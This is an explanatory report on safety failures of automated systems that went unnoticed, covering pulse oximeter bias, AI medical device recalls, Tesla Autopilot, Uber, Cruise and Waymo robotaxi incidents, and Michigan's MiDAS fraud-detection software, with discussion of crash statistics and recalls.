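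### Pulse oximeters

Medical devices had this kind of problem before AI. A pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on a finger, estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* describes early laboratory work on skin colour in which three common makes read too high when oxygen was low. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues reported that, among 10,000 hospital patients, Black patients were two to three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device failed to show. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* later found the same pattern on general wards in US veterans' hospitals.

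A pulse oximeter's average error can be small even when individual readings are far off. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study of 151,070 patients in which readings were on average 0.2 percentage points too low for white patients and 0.6 too high for Black patients. Individual errors varied much more among Black patients, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points, compared with 6.3 for white patients. The effect on patients' health is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review, found too few comparable studies for a firm conclusion.

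In this case, sound evidence was public long before most hospitals paid attention to it, so finding the weaknesses quickly would not have been enough to protect patients.

### Safety recalls of AI devices

By August 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices, more than three-quarters of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to test the new device on patients first.

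*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's database of safety recalls. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after approval.

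Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices still free of recalls after a given time, which accounts for many AI devices being too new to have had late recalls. The share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% were therefore recalled in their first year, and fewer than 1% a year in the fourth and fifth.

In one study, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a June 2026 study, also found that missing information on clinical studies was one of the factors most strongly linked to recalls. Neither study can show that validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for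 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because investors press for quick launches. These companies may also sell more units, which would give faults more chances to appear.

Recalls are also an incomplete record of hidden failures. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182, and most of the rest involved delays, loss of function or physical and biochemical hazards. A program that works as designed but doesn't help the doctor, as with CAD, may never prompt a recall. Repairs were often slow even after a recall. In November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

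## Why did crashes with driving automation repeat after the cause was known?

In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went under the trailer of a truck crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. Within 16 months two US agencies had explained why the car did not brake, but in March 2019 another Tesla driver died in almost the same way. Carmakers already knew that their systems couldn't handle crossing traffic, but nobody had measured how much harm this would do once drivers relied on the systems. For two years, a favourable crash statistic also made Autopilot look safer than the evidence justified.

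The fatal Uber crash in 2018 and the serious Cruise crash in 2023 had different causes. Uber's software wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Cruise's reacted to a rare kind of collision in a way its developers do not seem to have foreseen.

### The Williston crash

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can only recommend changes, described the first crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The car was going 74 mph on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, on a clear afternoon, when an oncoming truck turned left across the car's lanes. Neither Autopilot nor the separate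 emergency braking system reacted, and the driver didn't brake or steer.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, and its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains the lack of braking. Tesla's emergency braking worked only when both the camera and the radar detected an obstacle. The camera's chip relied on a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, and the radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road matched neither. None of the dozen carmakers NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target. An industry project had reported the same limitation in 2011.

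The flaw was therefore common to the industry, but drivers' exposure to it depended on where they used the system, since motorways have almost no crossing traffic. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on wherever it detected lane markings. Tesla's software used map data to classify roads, and it rated the first road of the Williston trip "non-preferred". It held the car to 5 mph above the speed limit there but left Autopilot available. It rated the road where the crash happened "preferred" and allowed Autopilot speeds of up to 90 mph, although side roads crossed it.

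The other safeguard was the driver. Autopilot gauged attention by measuring the small forces that hands exert on the steering wheel. It was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. It gave seven visual warnings and six chimes, and each time the driver touched the wheel and continued as before. NHTSA estimated that the truck was visible for at least seven seconds before impact, enough time for the car to travel about 760 feet.

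### A defect, or a driver's mistake?

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, because the systems had performed as designed. It considered distractions of more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable, and accepted that Tesla had dealt with the risk of misuse.

The NTSB also investigated the crash and was much more critical of the design. In September 2017 it gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. It recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find a better way to tell whether a driver is paying attention.

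Tesla has maintained that the driver is responsible. Its manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and said that avoiding collisions was up to them, and a reminder appeared each time they switched Autosteer on. According to the Associated Press (2024), Tesla still tells owners that the system can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at any time. This position is defensible, since the Williston driver had been warned repeatedly and an attentive driver would have had time to brake.

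Driving automation that needs supervision relies on drivers to keep watching the road, but the NTSB cited decades of research showing that people are poor at passively monitoring automation. A system that works nearly all the time also gives them little reason to keep looking. Board member Christopher Hart added that very few owners read the manual. NHTSA conceded in a footnote to its own report that manufacturers have to design for inattentive drivers. Telling drivers to keep watching doesn't remove the risk if a company can foresee that some will stop.

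In September 2016, Tesla updated Autopilot to shorten some of the permitted hands-off periods and lock a driver out of Autosteer after three ignored or repeated warnings. The update might well have stopped the Williston driver from using Autosteer for the whole trip. But at more than 45 mph with no vehicle ahead, drivers could still keep their hands off the wheel for two minutes before the first warning. A United Nations rule then about to take effect required a warning after 15 seconds. Drivers could also still use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic.

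### The 40% figure

In its closing report, NHTSA also stated that the crash rate of Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. This finding got more attention than anything in the report about trucks. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the figure the same day. Tesla cited it again in March 2018 after another driver died while using Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

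NHTSA's main metric was airbag deployments per million miles. The agency counted 86 in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards, so the rate fell from 1.33 to 0.81. According to a footnote, the figures covered all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on. In May 2018 NHTSA called the comparison "cursory" and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked.

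Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research company, had meanwhile asked NHTSA for the data and sued when the agency did not provide them. It received them in November 2018, 641 days after the request. Its *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) found that the mileage when Autosteer was installed was known for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. The table shows how NHTSA had handled the rest, except for 135 cars with other gaps in their records.

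| What the data recorded | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before (millions) | Deployments after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| A reading some time before and one some time after | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading some time after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading around installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

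The most obvious problem is that NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer in cars to which it had assigned no miles before Autosteer, which inflated the earlier crash rate. A larger distortion came from the cars with two separate mileage readings. NHTSA left out the roughly 59 million miles they drove between those readings, 2.6 times their counted mileage before Autosteer. The data are therefore consistent with either a large increase or a large decrease in this group's crash rate. The rate rose from about 0.44 to 0.71 per million miles if all the omitted miles came before installation, and fell from 1.59 to 0.37 if they all came after.

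For the cars with complete mileage, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21. The reanalysis shows that the 40% figure had no sound basis, but not that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. Quality Control Systems Corp. did not vouch for the underlying data, and its statistical model gave the odd result that cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed. The data also omitted any car wrecked before it could receive Autosteer, which would make the earlier period look safer than it was. On the other hand, some of the earlier miles predated automatic emergency braking, so the comparison may have credited Autosteer with the effect of that feature.

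Tesla replied that the reanalysis covered only about 1% of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot (Claims Journal, 2019). That is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about later versions, but it applies equally to the 40% figure, which came from the same data. Tesla had also begun publishing its own figures, which for the last quarter of 2018 showed one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.6 million without. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where any car has fewer crashes per mile, so part of the difference comes from the type of road.

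### What the average left out

On 1 March 2019, three weeks after the reanalysis came out, a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the car's speed as 69 mph and the truck's as about 11 mph. The car's driver took no evasive action, the trailer sheared off the roof, and he died. The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also named Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that carmakers set such limits. The NTSB had recommended both measures 18 months earlier.

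Even if the 40% figure had been correct, it would have been almost useless for judging this risk. Suppose that cars on Autopilot have one crash per 2.9 million miles and, to invent a figure, that one of them drives under a crossing truck every 300 million miles. Crossing trucks then account for about 1% of crashes, and eliminating the flaw would improve the overall rate only from one crash per 2.90 million miles to one per 2.93 million. But if each of those crashes kills one person, they add 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly a third of the American average for all driving in 2013. Any metric that counts a death the same as a dented bumper with a deployed airbag gives very little weight to a rare flaw, however deadly.

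The metric could even miss such a crash. At Williston the airbags did not deploy when the car hit the trailer, probably because passing underneath barely slowed it. They deployed 8.4 seconds later, when the car hit a utility pole. If the car had instead rolled to a stop in a field, this fatal crash on Autopilot would not have counted in the airbag statistic.

### From 956 crashes to a recall

A series of collisions with roadside emergency vehicles led NHTSA to open a new investigation, which it expanded in June 2022. The agency reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 that were initially alleged to involve Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excluded 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or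 object that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, often while cruise control stayed on.

All 14 deaths that NHTSA linked to foreseeable misuse came from the 211 frontal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where the agency could determine when it came into view, and for at least ten seconds in 19. Among 135 crashes with usable data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 2017 NHTSA had thought such long lapses in attention were uncommon. They may well be uncommon per mile, but crash data overrepresents them because it leaves out drivers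 who look up in time.

In one of the fatal crashes, a new Model Y hit the side of a turning truck at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, seven years after the Williston crash.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and found it an outlier, with weak checks on the driver and few limits on where it would operate. When a Tesla driver nudged the wheel, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. Competing systems paused and then resumed, which made correcting the car's course less of a nuisance. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust.

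The investigation was limited because nobody knows how many crashes happened on Autopilot. Tesla learned of crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device fired, the antenna survived and the car had a mobile signal. Only 18% of crashes reported to the police in 2021 involved an airbag deployment, so Tesla's published rates leave out most ordinary crashes. NHTSA's count of 467 crashes can't be turned into a reliable rate either. NHTSA based its case on the circumstances of the crashes, in which drivers who had satisfied Tesla's attention checks failed to react to things in plain view. It did not claim that Autopilot crashed more often than human drivers. The circumstances are probably the right kind of evidence for such a flaw, since a low average crash rate would not have ruled it out.

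In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with Autopilot. In its filing, Tesla accepted that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stronger checks on the driver.

### Whether the remedy worked

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, on the day it closed the old one. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when the agency tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in how driver warnings began before and after the update. Twenty crashes in about four months don't show that the update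 failed, because nobody had predicted how many there would be if it worked. The camera test is stronger evidence of a problem, since it suggests that a driver could cancel some of the update's benefit by covering the camera.

By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether drivers now pay attention. As of late 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding on whether the remedy works.

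Autopilot went on sale in October 2015. In January 2017, NHTSA publicly documented that it could not brake for crossing traffic, a discovery time of 15 months. The recall came almost seven years after that. Faster discovery would have helped the Williston driver, but preventing the later deaths required someone to act on information that was already public.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary but was looking at a phone. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

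| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | first detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | unknown object | assumes she is not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | assumes she is not moving |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | sometimes predicts travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | assumes she is not moving, then predicts travel along the next lane |
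| 1.5 | unknown object | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | recognises that she is in the car's path and begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | bicycle | sounds an alert and starts to slow |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the car hit her at 39 mph. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

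This case only partly fits the pattern of a latent failure. The car was a prototype on a public road, and Uber had no established safety record that could hide the flaw. The situation wasn't rare, since people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. The omission probably stayed hidden because a person was at the wheel. When a test driver brakes for someone the software has misjudged, the trip ends normally, and the company won't notice the failure unless it studies what the car would have done alone.

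Uber later removed the delay and changed how the software tracked and predicted people's movements. When Uber replayed the crash in a simulation, the new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Passing the test that exposed the flaw was a minimum requirement, as it was for KataGo's first repair. Uber sold the division in December 2020 without having put the cars into regular driverless service.

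### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it set off again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

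Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, and it could have kept looking sensible for a very long time. When Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars that November, it estimated that a collision like this, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles without a driver, so on that estimate the chance of at least one such crash was between about 5% and 39%. Cruise may have been unlucky, or it may have underestimated the risk. We can't tell which from one crash, because one crash in 5 million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million miles.

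Even if the crash had never happened, 5 million miles without such an event would show only, by the rule of three, that it happens less than about once in 1.7 million miles. That upper limit is six times the highest rate Cruise considered plausible. Even a careful reading of the mileage figures could not have exposed the flaw. To find it, someone would have had to ask what the car does when a person is underneath it, and then test that with a dummy.

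Recognizing the Autopilot flaw took no such imagination, because engineers had described it in 2011 and anyone could read about it after Williston. Tesla still needed to know how often drivers would use the system on roads with crossing traffic and stop watching. It could have learned this from its own records of where Autopilot was on and how often drivers' hands were on the wheel. It could also have made the question nearly irrelevant by blocking Autopilot on those roads, as the NTSB recommended, even without improving the detection of trucks.

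Cruise's flaw became public quickly, though Cruise did not announce it. Employees had seen video of the dragging within a day, but the company's first public account left it out. California's vehicle regulator disclosed the dragging on 24 October, when it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service, so the corrected software never built up a record on the road. By Cruise's estimate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year with the old software would have had one to ten such crashes annually.

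## Why did robotaxis with few serious crashes keep passing stopped school buses?

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's test fleet, has driven about 50 times as far without a driver as Cruise had, and its crash record is very good. But in the autumn of 2025, cameras repeatedly recorded its cars driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo and outsiders both noticed the fault within weeks, yet the cars were still passing stopped school buses four months after the company finished installing a fix.

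### What the crash record measures

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. The true rate is uncertain with so few crashes, but even 9, the top of the 95% confidence range for a count of 3, would be about 85% below the human figure. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

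The human figure comes from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, with more weight on the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo's figure comes from crash reports that NHTSA requires, which anyone can download. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human figure includes drunk and distracted drivers. But people don't report every crash to the police, and the serious-injury figure doesn't correct for that, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The gap is probably too large for these details to explain.

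None of these figures includes illegal passes in which nobody was hit, and a pass that hit a child would hardly have changed them. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. That is a 92.5% reduction, and an eighth crash would have lowered it to 91.4%. Waymo's safety chief still cited the crash record in response to the school-bus problem, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

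### How the fault arose

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If a waiting car is blocking a bus that is trying to move, the car should get out of the way, so the software has to predict what the bus will do next.

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With it, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo said that the feature that moves cars out of the way of priority vehicles had not caused this problem before. Like Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre, moving out of the way was a sensible rule that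 became dangerous when the software wrongly assessed the situation.

The repair gave staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo stressed that no collisions had occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That ability probably makes a robotaxi's illegal pass less dangerous than one by a driver who hasn't noticed the bus. But cameras and lasers can't detect a child hidden behind a bus, and the absence of collisions is weak evidence that the passes were safe. Austin's schools had recorded 24 passes by mid-January 2026. By the rule of three, 24 passes without a collision are compatible with a collision in up to about 12% of passes.

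### Who noticed, and when

The table sets Waymo's account in the recall report beside what outsiders recorded in 2025.

| Date | Waymo's account | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Releases the new software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September | Austin's bus cameras record Waymo cars passing from the first week of school |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on | A car in Atlanta drives around a stopped school bus, and the news media report it |
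| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events find the cause | NHTSA opens an investigation on 17 October |
| 5–17 November | Installs the repair | Austin's cameras record more passes, up to 14 November |
| 2–10 December | Decides on a recall and files it | Austin has recorded another pass on 1 December |

Waymo says its own field monitoring found the 22 September event, the first it attributes to the fault. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date, in which the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. The two may be the same event, though the descriptions differ slightly. Waymo did not say when its staff found the event, so it is unclear whether they would have investigated as early without the publicity.

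Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses that automatically record vehicles passing illegally, but officials checked the footage for Waymo cars only after hearing about Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district mails each ticket to the vehicle's registered owner, in this case Waymo. The company had received 25 tickets by March 2026 and paid each one on time, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Someone at Waymo was therefore handling evidence of the problem, whether or not it reached the engineers.

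NHTSA had just one reported incident when it opened its investigation, but it judged that earlier ones were very likely, based on its discussions with Waymo and the fleet's mileage. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. That mileage was a reason to suspect more incidents, although companies usually offer high mileage as evidence of safety. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, and a fleet that drives so far must meet stopped school buses often. Few of those encounters end up in the news. If, say, one illegal pass in 20 does, a single news report suggests about 20 passes. Austin had recorded 19 by mid-November, which supported NHTSA's reasoning.

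The August software can't have caused all of the passes. Waymo linked only 12 tickets to the fault, the earliest from 25 September, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 passes unexplained. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations going back to May 2025. Waymo's engineers were studying "increased rates" of such events, so some must have happened earlier. The new software probably made an existing problem worse.

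The August fault was therefore discovered less than two months after its release and about one month after most cars had it, compared with nine years for mammography software. Whatever caused the earlier passes took at least several months longer to notice than the August fault.

### Passes after the repair

On 5 November Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five since Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the morning and afternoon school runs until the problem was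 solved, but Waymo refused.

Those five passes are weak evidence that the repair had failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and all five had happened by the 14th. Later passes are stronger evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Waymo decided on a recall the next day, eight days after NHTSA had asked whether it planned one. The recall did not change how the cars drove, because all 3,067 already had the update.

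Also in early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). By mid-January the total was 24, an increase of five in about nine weeks, or roughly 0.6 a week, though the schools were closed for part of that time. The repair seems to have reduced the violations but not ended them.

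### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one of the later passes had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus on the other side of an Austin street. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee or contractor who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on while the bus still had its stop arms out.

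The car had done the right thing until it received that answer. The November update could not have prevented the mistake, because the update dealt with cars that moved to avoid blocking someone, and this car moved because a person had wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. A remote assistant is meant to help when the software is uncertain, but the assistant's own mistakes can also cause failures. These failures may be hard to test for, since a trial of the driving software alone would miss them.

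On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how the software or a remote assistant decides that a car may proceed past a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*). It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate.

The NTSB later added a pass on 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

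### The inquiry into the remedy

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall repair was good enough. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also investigate what caused the later incidents.

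Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), summarizing the filing, notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. This makes it hard to interpret the statement that most of them came after the repair. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while NHTSA could count later incidents for almost a year. More incidents could therefore have happened after the repair even if it had greatly reduced their weekly rate. The later incidents still show that the repair wasn't enough, since a car should never pass a school bus with its stop arm out.

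Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If this is right, the later changes have worked much better than the first repair. There were about 20 weeks of school between late March and early November, and at the autumn 2025 rate, Austin alone would have issued about 30 citations in those weeks. By the rule of three, zero citations in 20 weeks puts the true rate below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the earlier rate. This is decent evidence of an improvement, but it depends on Waymo's own statement and on whether the buses its cars meet have cameras. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

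Like the early repairs to Go programs, Waymo's first repair fixed the failure that people had already diagnosed and left others in place. Unlike the failures in Go programs, the remaining ones appeared during ordinary driving on school mornings in Austin, without anyone trying to make the cars fail.

### Are human drivers any better?

Waymo said that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. This may well be true, because human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's school district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before it hired a camera company in 2024, and a little over 7,000 a year afterwards, or about 13 for each of its 519 buses. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus that the Waymo car did.

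Comparing Waymo fairly with human drivers requires knowing how often each meets a stopped bus. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that Austin had mailed more than 6,700 tickets across all drivers since August 2025. Waymo's 19 violations equal about 0.3% of that total, so its cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.3% of the traffic that met Austin's stopped buses. Neither Waymo nor the district appears to have published that share. Waymo has said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, but that figure covers every city and comes without a human rate for comparison.

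The Austin official who spoke to The Texas Tribune had a different objection, that human drivers rarely reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair because one person meets far fewer school buses than a fleet does. But a ticket gives a human driver a reason to change immediately, while Waymo's cars all keep the same fault until engineers find the cause and install an update that works. That update then improves every car together, which tickets can't do for human drivers.

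### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 involve different faults but many of the same vehicles, so adding the numbers in the table would count many cars two or three times. "Generation" refers to successive versions of Waymo's driving system.

| Recall filed | Fault | Vehicles covered | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Drives on past a stopped school bus | 3,067, fifth generation | Software update, already installed |
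| 6 May 2026 | Slows but may not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | 3,791, fifth and sixth generation | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| 12 June 2026 | May enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed | 3,871, fifth generation | Limits on freeway driving, with a software update to follow |

The flooding fault fits the idea of a latent failure better than the school-bus fault does, because floods on fast roads are rare and a car may drive for years without meeting one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers driving systems going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been present for four years before the incident on 20 April 2026. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected deep water, slowed, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo restricted its cars' operation in flood-prone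 places and weather.

Waymo limited freeway driving in June while it worked on a software update, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). After it resumed freeway service, its cars again drove into active work zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which an officer slows all the traffic behind a patrol car. On 11 November California's vehicle regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, which it had been doing in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

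Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control, where a person directs vehicles by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The 95% figure can't be used to judge any of the freeway faults, because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

Waymo reduced its cars' exposure to floods and freeways while it looked for a permanent repair. It could have done the same for school buses by accepting the Austin district's demand. That would have taken its cars off the city's streets for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, so its refusal is understandable commercially. But because it refused, Waymo was testing each new repair on streets where children were getting on and off buses.

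## How did fraud detection systems go wrong without anyone noticing?

Fraud detection has no equivalent of the school bus cameras that let people count the failures of Waymo's cars. A fraud detector can accuse an honest person or miss a thief, and its operator may never learn of either mistake unless someone complains. For 22 months, Michigan's unemployment agency let software find people guilty of fraud, and it later reversed 85% of the findings the software had made alone. Card issuers more often worry about missing fraud, because many of the cases they miss come to light only when customers read their statements.

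### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, it cost about $44 million and was partly intended to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. The software, which a federal judge later described as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", followed fixed rules called logic trees.

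*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains the process. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what people had said when claiming benefits. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the software recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. The program had no way to judge intent, which separates fraud from an error on a form.

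A notice then gave the claimant 30 days to appeal. After that, the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages to recover the benefits, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. The state demanded that Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

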